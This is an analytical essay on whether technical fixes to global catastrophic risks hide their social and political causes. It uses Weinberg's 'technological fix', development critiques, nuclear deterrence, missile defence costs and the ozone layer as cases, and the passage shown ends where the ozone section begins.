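# Do technical solutions to global catastrophic risks hide their social and political causes?

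## The argument and how it can be tested

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to people across the world. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, puts the threshold roughly between ten thousand and ten million deaths. Nuclear war, severe pandemics and extreme climate change are the usual examples. An existential risk is the worst kind, one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future.

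Much of the work on these risks seeks technical solutions, such as a vaccine, a substitute for a harmful chemical, or a way of training AI systems to behave. Critics say that describing a global danger as a technical problem hides its cultural, economic and political causes. Because those causes remain, they add, the danger persists or comes back in another form. Defenders answer that technical measures save lives now, that social change is slow and may never come, and that a society can pursue both.

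### Weinberg's case for the fix

The physicist Alvin Weinberg helped to design the first nuclear reactors during the Second World War and later ran the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. He coined the phrase "technological fix" in 1965 and promoted it for years in speeches, essays and letters to officials, as the historian Sean Johnston (2018) recounts in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*. Weinberg (1978) defined it most clearly in *Beyond the Technological Fix*, as resolving a social problem by skilful use of technology, with "little or no alteration of social behavior".

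Weinberg (1966) argued in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* that a social problem exists because many individuals behave in ways that society finds unacceptable. The traditional remedy is to persuade or force them all to behave differently, for example to have fewer children, drive more carefully, or waste less water. They resist because they would have to give up something now for a distant and shared benefit. An engineering project requires decisions by far fewer people. Weinberg pointed out that mobilizing the Manhattan Project was a comparatively simple task once President Roosevelt had chosen to pursue atomic energy. So he asked how many social problems engineers could get around without anyone first removing the causes.

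Weinberg gave several examples of technical solutions to social problems. An intrauterine device requires a woman to be motivated only once, rather than every day as with the contraceptive pill. Reformers wanted Californians to use less water or live somewhere wetter, but Weinberg wanted to desalinate seawater with nuclear reactors. He took from the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader the point that making cars safer reduces road deaths sooner than campaigning for careful driving. He also thought that mass production had given workers much of what Marxists hoped to get from redistribution, and that the hydrogen bomb had kept the peace better than the churches had.

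Weinberg then conceded much of this. He wrote that technological solutions to social problems tend to be "incomplete and metastable", meaning that they hold only until something disturbs them, and that they tend to replace one social problem with another. He agreed with his opponents that fixes are temporary expedients at best and that putting one into effect requires a social decision. He thought technology would never replace social engineering, but would give reformers more options and, above all, "buy time" for gradual rather than violent change. Twelve years later he described a "band-aid society", in which fixes are laid over earlier fixes, and he did not expect anything better.

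Two of his remarks help the critics' case more than he seems to have noticed. He observed that a neat technical solution draws attention to the problem it solves, and doubted that Americans would have worried nearly as much about running short of energy if nuclear power had not been at hand. He also ended the 1966 essay by urging the government to put its laboratories and contractors to work on social problems, partly because the apparatus most readily available to it was technological. The leading advocate of technological fixes was himself describing how the tools a government owns influence which problems it works on.

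Weinberg's forecasts fared badly where they depended on large social arrangements. In 1966 he had "little doubt" that huge nuclear desalting plants would appear on many dry coasts within ten to twenty years. Johnston reports that the Soviet Union, Japan and India built small ones, but the Johnson administration did not pursue his larger scheme for farming and industry around giant reactors. Richard Meier, a chemist turned planner whose ideas Weinberg admired, called the earlier complexes of this type "dismal failures" because their planners had neglected settlement, law, custom, education and marketing. Weinberg had valued nuclear technology for sparing people a change of habits, but his 1978 plan for it required an institution more durable than most states. He wanted to confine American reactors to about a hundred permanent sites, tended indefinitely by dedicated professionals, and his model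 was the people who have maintained the Dutch dikes for about a thousand years.

### The critique in steps

Spelled out, the critics' argument has five steps:

1. A large risk has many causes, some of them physical and some social.
2. Experts who frame the risk technically pick out the causes that a device or method can change.
3. Attention, money and authority go to the people who can work on those causes.
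4. The other causes keep working.
5. The risk therefore persists, or returns in another form.

Both sides can accept that risks have many causes and that every description leaves some out. The argument becomes contentious when it moves from how risks are described to how money is spent on them, and again when it infers that a danger remains because some of its causes do. That second inference fails whenever a harm needs all its causes at once. A fire needs fuel, oxygen and heat, so removing any one of them puts it out. To show that a danger will persist or return, the critic needs to identify a social condition that can produce the harm in more than one way, so that blocking one route leaves others open. Probably only some risks have that structure, and we can't identify them from the general argument alone.

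Critics also tend to conflate three claims that need different evidence. The first is that technical experts don't mention social causes. This is the easiest claim to prove, since it can be checked by reading what the experts write, but it is also the least damaging. Weinberg mentioned social causes repeatedly. In 1967 he wrote that burglar alarms would do nothing about poverty or broken homes as causes of crime, but he recommended them anyway. Conversely, a paper on vaccine chemistry can leave out poverty without taking any money from anti-poverty programmes.

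A stronger charge is that people do less to address social causes because a technical fix exists or because they expect one. This is called crowding out, though writers on climate often call it moral hazard or mitigation deterrence. To show it, a critic has to compare effort before and after the fix appeared, or between people who know of a fix and people who do not, as some experiments on climate policy have tried to do. Low effort alone does not prove crowding out, since effort may have been low before the fix. Crowding out is easily confused with risk compensation, in which people take more risks because a protective measure has made each risky act safer, as when a driver with better brakes drives faster. Risk compensation can reduce the benefit of a fix even if effort on reform does not change.

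The third claim is that the social causes deserved priority. Proving it means estimating what reform would have achieved with the same effort, how soon, and with what side effects. When the sociologists Eugene Burns and Kenneth Studer called Weinberg's ideas simplistic in the 1970s, he replied that social fixes go wrong more often than technological ones because they address the root of the problem. His examples were Marxism and, on a smaller scale, the American speed limit of 55 miles per hour. The limit saved fuel and, by his estimate, probably 10,000 lives a year, but it slowed every driver down, whereas more efficient cars would have saved the fuel without slowing anyone down. These examples are hand-picked and prove little, but he was right that a critic who counts the failures of technological fixes must also count those of social reforms.

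Burns and Studer made a narrower point that has held up better. They argued that safer cars and the polio vaccine worked because they served values people already held. In their view, poverty was different because it was bound up with social structure and rising expectations, and Weinberg's fixes mostly suited problems that earlier technology had created.

The same argument now appears in two versions in debates about AI. In one, AI is the fix. People who expect a clever enough machine to cure diseases and stop climate change have less reason to reform the institutions behind those problems, and they may leave their political duties to the machine. In the other, AI is the danger and the fix is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Here the neglected causes are competition and incentives. A developer who spends time on safety falls behind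 its rivals, and a company that deploys a risky system keeps the profits while everyone else shares the risk of catastrophe. Both versions give plausible reasons to expect crowding out, but neither includes a measurement of it. Supporters of the second version also tend to overlook that developers in a race skip safety work because it is slow and expensive, so a technique that made it quick and cheap would reduce the pressure to skip it even without market reform.

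### Where the idea comes from

The ecologist Garrett Hardin, whom Weinberg got to know in California in 1966, popularized a version of the critique two years later in *The Tragedy of the Commons*. Hardin defined a technical solution as one that needs a change only in the techniques of the natural sciences, with little or no change in human values or morality, and argued that some problems have none. He took the idea from what Jerome Wiesner and Herbert York, two former government science advisers, had written about the nuclear arms race, and applied it to population. In his example, herders who share a pasture each gain by adding one more animal, but all of them bear the damage. He thought new strains of wheat could not save a growing population from the same logic, and he called for coercion that people would agree to impose on one another. Population has turned out to be a weak example,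 because crop yields rose and birth rates fell across most of the world, mostly without the coercion he wanted. His claim is also stronger than the one at issue here. Hardin said some problems have no technical solution, whereas the later critics say a technical solution may exist, and even work, but still hide the problem's social and political causes.

That second idea owes most to anthropologists who studied foreign aid. In *The anti-politics machine* (1990), James Ferguson examined a project in Thaba-Tseka, a mountain district of Lesotho, a small country surrounded by South Africa. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2022) retells the case in detail. In 1975 the World Bank described Lesotho as a society of subsistence farmers whose failing soil had driven the young men abroad for work, and whose cattle went unsold for want of good markets. The Bank's observations were accurate, but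 its explanation was wrong. Men from Lesotho had worked in South African mines for more than a century, and over 60 percent of the area's young men were doing so. Even in the best years, a typical household grew less than half its food. Families kept cattle as savings for old age and for marriage payments, and they knew the market price almost to the day. They complained about labour practices and immigration law, for which the Bank's experts had no programme.

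The project therefore offered better farming methods, roads and access to markets. It worked through a ruling party that had lost the 1970 election and refused to leave office. The party took land from its opponents for woodlots and pony breeding, steered jobs to its supporters, and gained a new district capital that also served as a military base. Villagers tore up the saplings, and someone drove the ponies off a cliff. The foreign staff could not understand why anyone would object to the woodlots or the ponies.

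Ferguson explained this by what the agencies' experts were trying to do, not by stupidity. He told Gilman and Ticktin, in *Humanity interview with James Ferguson, pt. 1*, that the experts were very good at making "usable objects", descriptions of a country to which an agency could attach a programme, and were not trying to do good anthropology. Tania Li, in *Development, rendering technical, and practices of assemblage*, found a similar practice in Indonesia from colonial times to the present, which she calls "rendering technical". Experts set the limits of a problem to suit their techniques, leave out the processes that make people poor, and concentrate on what the poor lack or do wrong. In a passage from her book *The Will to Improve*, reproduced in Cochrane's *Thought Provokers*, Li pairs this with an earlier step, identifying deficiencies that someone ought to put right.

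The Lesotho case is strong evidence that a technical description can conceal politics and that the concealment can do harm, but it is weaker evidence about technical fixes that work. The Thaba-Tseka project also failed as farming, because many of its methods did not suit the terrain, so it cannot show what happens to social causes when a fix works. Astral Codex Ten's reviewer draws a broader lesson that even a well-run randomized trial measures only the variables its designers chose. A programme can therefore pass every test its own framing suggests and still do harm that nobody looked for.

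Two philosophers carried the critique into environmental debates. Arne Naess objected in the 1970s that enthusiasm for technical solutions protects existing ways of life and narrows the problem to suit them. Alan Drengson argued that short-term fixes hide the deeper sources of trouble (both summarized in Johnston 2018, *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All*). The writer Evgeny Morozov gave the habit its current name, solutionism, in *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013). He mostly criticized software companies that recast messy social situations as neat problems with computable answers. Part of his complaint was that solutionists have an answer ready before anyone has worked out what the question is, or whether the supposed defect needed fixing.

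### What makes a cause a root cause

All these critics rely on some idea of deeper causes, but it is hard to establish which causes are deeper. In August 1965 the harsh police treatment of a Black motorist set off a week of rioting in Watts, a district of Los Angeles. Two days after it ended, Weinberg wrote to President Johnson's science adviser to suggest air-conditioning the slums. Riots seemed to happen in the hottest weather, he reasoned, so cooling would go "directly to one of the roots of the trouble", namely personal discomfort. He soon put the cost at $40 million for some 150,000 dwellings. Johnston, who found the letters, contrasts this with the rioters' anger at racism, poverty and lack of opportunity. Most readers will find those more plausible as root causes. But Weinberg and his critics both spoke of roots, so we can't tell from the word alone who was right.

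In *An Essay on Metaphysics* (1940), the British philosopher R. G. Collingwood argued that in practical life people give the name "the cause" to whichever condition of an event they themselves can produce or prevent. When a car skids on a bend and overturns, the driver blames his speed, the county surveyor blames the road surface, and the manufacturer blames the design of the car. All of these conditions contributed, and each person names the one he can change. If Collingwood is right, the critics' central observation, that engineers pick the causes engineers can change, is true but proves less than they hope, because lawyers, teachers and campaigners do the same. A critic who blames a danger on nationalism or capitalism, but has no way to change either, has named a cause that nobody can yet act on.

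Bruce Link and Jo Phelan, two American sociologists of health, offered a firmer argument in 1995. In nineteenth-century cities, the poor died younger than the rich, largely from infections that bad water and crowding helped to spread. Sanitation and vaccines prevented most of those infections, but the poor still died younger, now more often from heart disease and cancer. Link and Phelan argued that money, knowledge, power and social connections help people avoid whatever is dangerous at the time, using whatever protection is available. They called a social condition a fundamental cause if it keeps producing harm in new ways after people have blocked the old ones.

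This idea can be tested. If resources lengthen life because people use them to protect themselves, the gap in death rates between rich and poor should be wider for diseases that people know how to prevent than for diseases that nobody can prevent. In 2004, Phelan, Link and colleagues compared American deaths from both kinds of disease and found broadly that pattern.

The idea needs to be applied to global risks with care. In Link and Phelan's account, the mortality gap between rich and poor persists, but mortality itself fell greatly for both groups, and sanitation and vaccines account for much of that decline. A fundamental cause can therefore exist alongside a fix that saved millions of lives. A global catastrophe has no such gap to measure, so the critic must instead look for cases where the same social condition, such as rivalry between states, produces a comparable danger by a new route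 after a technical measure has closed the old one.

That prediction can be proved wrong if the critic says in advance which harm is meant and how long to wait. Vaccination campaigns had wiped out smallpox by 1980, and it has not returned, although poverty remained. A critic who predicted its return would have been wrong, even though poor people did go on dying early of other causes. A critic who hasn't specified a harm and a period can always point to some later problem, such as those deaths, and call it the old one in a new form.

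### When a fix works

In a 2008 essay in *Nature*, the science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz and the economist Richard Nelson asked what successful technological fixes have in common. They compared vaccination with the teaching of reading, both of which matter to society and have been studied for generations. Vaccination has made enormous progress. For reading, according to ASU News' summary of the essay, *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, they saw no method that had achieved lasting dominance and no compelling evidence of better results even over a century. Advocates of systematic phonics would dispute that there has been so little progress. Sarewitz and Nelson drew three rules from the contrast.

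The first is that the technology must largely embody the link between cause and effect. A vaccine contains almost everything that matters for preventing the disease, so it works even in what they call the "notoriously dysfunctional" American health care system. A reading method, by contrast, works only through a teacher, a classroom and a school. Pielke puts the rule more bluntly in *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix*, saying that a technology should do what it is advertised to do, as a dam should reliably store water. He adds that technologies that meet this rule still have drawbacks.

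The second rule is that people must be able to judge the effects by fairly uncontroversial criteria. When the benefit is plain, doctors, parents, schools, insurers, manufacturers and regulators can coordinate without agreeing on much else. People have opposed vaccines on moral and practical grounds since the earliest ones, but the technology has still advanced over the long run, partly because its results are hard to dispute.

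The third rule is that research is most likely to be decisive when it improves a standardized technical core that already exists. Vaccination had such a core more than two centuries ago, developed through trial and error guided by folk wisdom, well before anyone understood immunity. Where no core exists, Sarewitz and Nelson advise governments to describe their research programmes as basic exploration with a significant chance of failure, and to stop advertising them as short- or medium-term solutions.

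These rules separate Weinberg's own examples fairly well. A seat belt restrains the passenger whatever the driver's habits, and anyone can measure its effect by counting deaths. Supplying air conditioning to Watts to prevent riots fails the rules, because Weinberg's only evidence was a correlation between riots and hot weather.

The rules also count against part of the critique. A fix that satisfies them is powerful because it gets past the political and organizational obstacles that slow everything else, so it succeeds by leaving social causes alone. The critique then properly applies to technical fixes for problems that resemble reading instruction. Many global risks may belong in that group, if only because of the second rule. People can see whether a measles vaccine works within a few seasons, because the disease keeps coming back. They cannot measure protection in this way against a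 catastrophe that has never happened or that comes once in several lifetimes. Officials can count the devices they have bought, but not the catastrophes those devices averted. Political reformers have the same problem, so the difficulty favours neither side. Evidence about these risks therefore has to come from things people can observe in the meantime, such as stockpiles, emissions, outbreaks and near misses.

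### Four questions for every case

The disagreement becomes manageable with the same four questions for each danger:

1. What is the technical answer?
2. Which causes does it leave alone?
3. What happened to the effort spent on those causes?
4. What became of the risk?

The first question establishes what the device or method was supposed to do, so that nobody blames it for failing at something else. The second is whether the social causes could produce the danger again by another route, not just whether experts mentioned those causes.

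Most of the dispute over crowding out falls under the third question, and so does the defence that a fix buys time. That defence can be tested because it requires somebody to have worked on the slower change during the time the fix bought. If treaties, laws or institutions advanced while the fix limited the danger, Weinberg's account fits the case. If effort declined once the fix arrived, the critics' account fits better. If effort was negligible both before and after, the case supports neither account, though the neglect may still be wrong.

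The fourth question needs the most caution, because a risk can fall for reasons unrelated to the fix and can rise in spite of it. It also has more than two possible answers, since a danger may end, shrink, stay the same, or be replaced by a lesser or greater one. The answers to the four questions help in judging whether social causes deserved priority, but they do not settle it. The most useful evidence on priority comes from dangers that people addressed with both a technical fix and a political settlement, because these cases sometimes show how much each contributed and whether either would have worked alone.

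## Nuclear war: the hydrogen bomb and missile defence

In 1966 Weinberg wrote that Edward Teller, the physicist who had pushed hardest for the hydrogen bomb, may have supplied "the nearest thing to a Quick Technological Fix" for war. He argued that the bomb had strengthened the instinct for self-preservation so much that it would now take a far greater provocation to start a large war, even though people had not become more tolerant or understanding. He thought Soviet leaders had already become less militant, and he hoped China's would too as they got used to the weapon.

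He admitted that this peace was fragile. In the short term, whoever struck first still had a large advantage. In the long term, peace could not be permanent until the gap between rich and poor nations closed. He proposed more technology to address both weaknesses. Civil defence, such as shelters, would reduce what an irresponsible leader could gain by attacking. Nuclear desalination plants, at about $4 billion a year, would water enough farmland to feed ten million more people each year, and would calm disputes such as the one between Israel and its neighbours over the Jordan River.

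The civil defence proposal shares a flaw with later schemes, which is that shelters also protect a country from retaliation if it attacks first. If fear of retaliation keeps the peace, a leader whose people are sheltered has less reason to avoid war. A rival cannot tell whether the shelters are meant for defence or for attack, and it can restore its threat by building more bombs. Congress never paid for shelters on the scale Weinberg wanted, so his idea went untested. Switzerland built shelters for nearly its whole population, but it had no nuclear weapons and did not threaten other countries.

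### Did the bomb keep the peace?

Weinberg's main claim has lasted better than his plans for shelters. American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea until 1953, before China had the bomb. No great powers have fought a full-scale war since, although the United States and the Soviet Union were bitter rivals for four decades. India and Pakistan fought three large wars before they openly tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and have fought only on a much smaller scale since. Defenders of deterrence add that leaders drew back in several crises, above all over Cuba in 1962, because they understood what would follow.

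The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that the peace would have held without nuclear weapons, because the memory of the Second World War was deterrent enough and the main powers were fairly content with the borders it left. Nobody can test this claim. The absence of nuclear war so far also does not show that the risk was low. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year, the world would have had a 45% chance of getting through eighty years without one. At the same rate, it would face an even chance of nuclear war within the next seventy years.

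Several of the near misses came from faulty machines rather than hostile leaders. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm. Deterrence works by influencing people who are deciding whether to attack, so it can't prevent a war that starts by accident.

### Locks on the weapons

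Engineers have had more success in preventing accidents and unauthorised use. Around 1960, members of Congress visiting Europe found American bombs loaded on allied aircraft, with little more than a single American sentry to stop a pilot from taking off with one. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe. These locks, called permissive action links, keep a weapon from arming until someone enters a code that the crew does not hold. Later designs disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

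Other devices guard against accidents. In 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of its arming steps, and a single low-voltage switch probably prevented an explosion. Designers later added switches that stay open until the weapon has been through the accelerations of a real flight, and explosives that are much less likely to detonate in a fire or on impact.

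None of this affected the rivalry between Washington and Moscow, and it did not need to. A lock operates almost entirely inside the weapon, so it meets the first of Sarewitz and Nelson's rules, and engineers can test it without waiting for a war. It also does not weaken the rival's ability to retaliate, so the rival has no reason to respond, and both sides are safer if neither can launch by mistake.

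The locks may have made it easier for Congress to accept American weapons on allied soil, where their number rose to about 7,300 by 1971. That would be a kind of risk compensation, though NATO had planned much of the build-up before the locks existed. Military resistance more clearly limited the locks' benefit. Commanders feared that a lock would stop a weapon from working when they needed it, and American missile submarines had no comparable locks until the 1990s.

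### From Reagan's initiative to Golden Dome

In March 1983 President Reagan asked the scientists who had created nuclear weapons to make them "impotent and obsolete". His Strategic Defense Initiative, which opponents nicknamed Star Wars, studied lasers, particle beams and interceptors in orbit. It cost about $30 billion over a decade but produced no shield. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* credits the programme with great technological advances and blames changing priorities and unsteady funding for the failure to build more. A panellist quoted by The Washington Times (2025) partly blamed the cost of launching thousands of satellites.

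The current US system is far smaller, with 44 interceptors in Alaska and California meant to stop a few missiles from North Korea. They have hit their targets in a little over half of tests. In *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense*, Lamb, Grego and colleagues (2025) assessed the system for the American Physical Society, the professional body of American physicists. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome A Scientific Assessment*, they concluded that for the next 15 years the system could not reliably stop more than the simplest attacks by a few unsophisticated missiles.

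In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger system, now called Golden Dome, to protect the country from missiles of every kind. Its director, General Michael Guetlein, puts the cost at $185 billion. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a system with the capabilities in Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The two figures cover different periods. They probably also cover different systems, because the Pentagon has kept most of the design secret and CBO had to assume its own. Guetlein says outside estimates multiply the price of old systems. *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility* (Novelly, 2026) reported that CBO told senators it had received its first briefing from Guetlein's office only five days before a hearing in late September.

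DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that the Pentagon aims for a first working version of the Golden Dome missile defence system by summer 2028 and a finished system in 2035. Congress gave the programme nearly $25 billion in a one-off budget law in 2025, and officials have committed all of it. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon requested another $17.1 billion by the same route but only $398 million in the ordinary budget. Senate appropriators objected in November 2026, offered $9.4 billion through ordinary accounts, and called for an independent cost estimate. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome, Munitions Funding Protections Needed* reported that the White House then asked Congress for permission to spend $5 billion more under a stopgap budget.

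### Why physicists doubt the shield

A long-range missile burns its engines for only three to five minutes. Its warheads then coast through space for about twenty minutes and re-enter the atmosphere about a minute before reaching their targets. A defence can attack in any of these phases, but each has its own difficulty.

Space has no air to slow light objects, so a metal-coated balloon follows the same path as a warhead weighing hundreds of kilograms. An attacker can release dozens of balloons and hide the warhead inside one. Moving the interceptors into orbit doesn't help. *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026) points out that hitting the objects early in their flight leaves sensors less time to tell them apart. Any country that can build a long-range missile and a warhead to fit it, including North Korea, can also build effective decoys.

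Golden Dome's planners therefore want to hit missiles while their engines are still burning, before they release anything. Only interceptors already close by can arrive in time, and satellites in low orbit spend most of each circuit over other parts of the Earth. CBO estimates that stopping ten missiles launched at nearly the same moment would take 7,800 armed satellites, or 780 per missile. Each would cost $22 million and last about five years before drag from the thin upper atmosphere brought it down. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* puts the cost of this layer at $743 billion. Four generations of satellites at $22 million each would account for about $690 billion of that.

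Cheaper launches have removed part of the obstacle that Reagan's programme faced, but the cost of defence still rises with the number of missiles. If the attacker adds one missile to a salvo from the same area, the defender needs about 780 more satellites, which cost roughly $17 billion every five years. Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, said in 1985 that a defence is worth building only if adding to it costs less than adding to the attack. Guetlein is counting on new technology to lower the price, but on CBO's figures, adding satellites costs far more than adding missiles.

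The limited success of defences in the Middle East is weak evidence about this problem, because Israel's Iron Dome intercepts short-range rockets, which are much slower than long-range missiles, carry no decoys and threaten a small area. Tom Karako, an expert who supports missile defence and questions CBO's assumptions, conceded to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that no air defence can protect the entire country all the time.

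### How many warheads get through

Even fairly reliable interceptors can leave a country poorly protected against a large attack. Suppose a rival launches 300 warheads and the defender fires two interceptors at each. Each interceptor succeeds 70% of the time, which is better than the existing system has managed in tests, and a miss by one doesn't change the other's chance of success. The probability that both miss is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so on average 27 of the 300 warheads get through, and each could destroy much of a city.

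The chance of stopping all 300 warheads is 0.91 to the power of 300, which is less than one in a trillion. Firing five interceptors at each warhead would take 1,500 interceptors. This would bring the average number getting through below one, but there would still be about an even chance that at least one warhead gets through.

The figure of 27 also depends on favourable assumptions. The table keeps the same 600 interceptors and changes one assumption at a time.

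| Attack | Average number of warheads that get through |
|---|---|
| 300 warheads, no decoys, independent failures | 27 |
| 300 warheads, each with one convincing decoy | 90 |
| 300 warheads, each with nine convincing decoys | 258 |
| 300 warheads, with a 10% chance of a fault that disables every interceptor | 43 |
| 600 warheads, no decoys | 180 |

With one decoy per warhead, the defender faces 600 objects and has one shot at each, so 30% of the warheads survive. With nine per warhead, there are 3,000 objects, and the 600 interceptors would on average engage only 60 real warheads and destroy 42.

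Shared failures are harder to see in advance. All the interceptors may run the same software and rely on the same radars, so a single error can make them all fail. In the fourth line of the table, each interceptor still has an overall success rate of 70%, but a common fault disables them all in one attack out of ten. The average number of warheads that get through rises only from 27 to 43, but in that one attack all 300 do. A less drastic kind of shared failure affects one warhead at a time. If whatever makes the first interceptor miss a warhead, such as an unexpected shape or spin, also makes the second miss, 90 warheads get through.

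The last line matters most for an arms race. If the attacker adds 300 warheads, 153 more get through. The defender would need about 1,030 more interceptors to bring the total getting through back to 27.

### Why rivals build more

The same arithmetic explains why rivals react even to an imperfect shield. Suppose a country believes it can deter attack only if 100 of its warheads would reach their targets. Without a shield to overcome, it needs 100 warheads that survive a first strike, but against the 600 interceptors in the example it needs about 440 such warheads. Cautious planners will assume that the shield works better than its critics say, and will build still more.

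Missile defence looks most threatening when combined with a first strike. An American defence that could never stop the whole Russian arsenal might stop the few missiles that survived an American attack. The United States may have no such plan, but Russia and China can't rely on that. Reagan acknowledged in his 1983 speech that other countries could see defences paired with offensive weapons as part of an aggressive policy.

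Nuclear powers have several times responded to missile defences by developing ways to get past them. When the Soviet Union built interceptors around Moscow in the 1960s, the United States put several warheads on each missile, partly to overwhelm them, and Britain spent years developing decoys. In 1972 the two superpowers agreed to limit missile defences so that neither would have to keep building weapons to overcome the other's. President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from that treaty in 2002. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented a manoeuvring glider, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear torpedo as Russia's answer. These weapons avoid the path through space that American interceptors cover. A critic of technical solutions would predict roughly this pattern, in which rivals find new ways around a technical barrier.

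Countries also add warheads for reasons other than overcoming missile defences. Putting several warheads on one missile let American planners hit more targets, and China was digging hundreds of new missile silos years before Trump announced Golden Dome. In *Defending America*, Trachtenberg (2025), a former Pentagon official, sees the growth of the Russian and Chinese arsenals as a reason for stronger defences, because it leaves the United States open to nuclear blackmail. On this view, a limited shield is useful even if it could never stop a full attack, since a rival could no longer threaten to fire just one or two missiles. CBO's findings partly support this view. CBO expects that its version of the system could fully engage an attack from North Korea or a small one from Russia or China, but warns that a rival might respond by planning a larger attack, which would overwhelm the system.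 In May 2026, Xi Jinping and Putin jointly called Golden Dome a threat to global strategic stability, GDN Online reported.

### What reduced the arsenals

The world had roughly 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 today, and none of that reduction came from missile defence. Technology played a part, since accurate missiles replaced large numbers of bombs, and the American stockpile had shrunk by about a quarter between 1967 and 1986. But the steep fall came after Mikhail Gorbachev changed Soviet policy and the Cold War ended. A 1987 treaty abolished a class of missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Another in 1991 limited long-range weapons, and that autumn the American and Soviet presidents withdrew thousands of short-range ones without a treaty.

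Politics made these cuts possible, but the cuts also depended on technical work. Each side needed satellites and on-site inspectors to count the other's missiles, just as it needed seismometers to check compliance with limits on nuclear tests. The technology supported an agreement that already dealt with the rivalry, rather than replacing one.

The political settlement has proved fragile too. New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. That left the two largest arsenals without limits for the first time in more than half a century, according to the Associated Press's *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026). Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention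 reports of an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months. Russia had offered to keep the old limits, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). China has refused three-way cuts because it has only about 600 warheads, while the other two have 5,000 or more each.

On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", repeating what Reagan and Gorbachev had said in 1985. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). The next day, the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal two-way or three-way negotiations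 (Kommersant, *Рябков*, 2026).

### Which of the critics' claims hold up

The claim that technical experts ignore social causes is weak in the case of nuclear war. Weinberg wrote about the gap between rich and poor nations, Reagan about how a missile shield would look to others, and Trachtenberg's argument starts from political rivalry.

The evidence for crowding out is mixed. The strongest example comes from Reykjavik in October 1986, when Reagan and Gorbachev discussed abolishing all their nuclear weapons. The talks collapsed because Gorbachev wanted to confine work on the shield to the laboratory and Reagan refused. The dispute over a shield that did not exist blocked the most ambitious disarmament proposal of the Cold War, although perhaps neither government could have carried it out. Yet the treaty on shorter-range missiles followed within fourteen months, after Gorbachev stopped insisting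 on those limits. The physicist Andrei Sakharov had told a Moscow forum that the Soviet Union could defeat the shield cheaply. Some of Reagan's supporters argue that the initiative led the Soviet Union to negotiate. In 2026 Golden Dome is one more obstacle to talks, but the war in Ukraine and China's refusal to negotiate would probably have prevented a treaty even without it.

Missile defence makes the other side less willing to disarm, so it can undermine a political solution even when everyone at home still wants one. In the usual form of crowding out, people stop caring about a political solution because they feel protected, but there is little sign that this happened with Americans and arms control.

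The third claim, that the social causes deserved priority, has the best support, at least when the alternative is a shield meant to stop a large attack. Agreement and a change in relations led to the removal of more than four-fifths of the world's warheads, while four decades of work on missile defence have produced a system that might stop a handful. This doesn't show that governments should have pursued disarmament instead of deterrence from the start. Soviet leaders before Gorbachev showed little interest in deep cuts, and if the bomb did prevent a war in those years, it provided the time Weinberg said it would. The claim fails for weapon locks, which cost little, provoked nobody, and would have been worth fitting however the negotiations went.

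## The ozone layer: substitute chemicals and a treaty

Ozone loss is the hardest case for critics of technical solutions. Chemical companies replaced one family of compounds with others, people kept their refrigerators and spray cans, and the danger decreased.

The compounds that damaged the ozone layer were themselves introduced as a technological fix. Refrigerators in the 1920s ran on gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household if they leaked. Around 1930 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, and his colleagues introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon that do not burn and are barely toxic. Manufacturers later used them in air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam, and as solvents for cleaning electronics.

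### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 30 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. CFCs are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. They drift upwards for years, until strong ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom, which reacts with ozone in two steps:

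Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged, so it can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a less reactive compound.

Ozone loss is fastest over Antarctica. In winter, a ring of wind called the polar vortex traps air cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles turn the chlorine back into reactive forms. When sunlight returns in spring, the chlorine destroys much of the ozone within weeks, causing the seasonal thinning known as the ozone hole. The most common CFCs stay in the air for 50 to 100 years, so the hole will keep forming for decades after production ends.

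In 2009, Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues simulated what would have happened if CFC production had kept growing by 3% a year. In their simulation, two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065, and the summer sun in a city like Washington burned fair skin in about five minutes.

### From the warning to the phase-out

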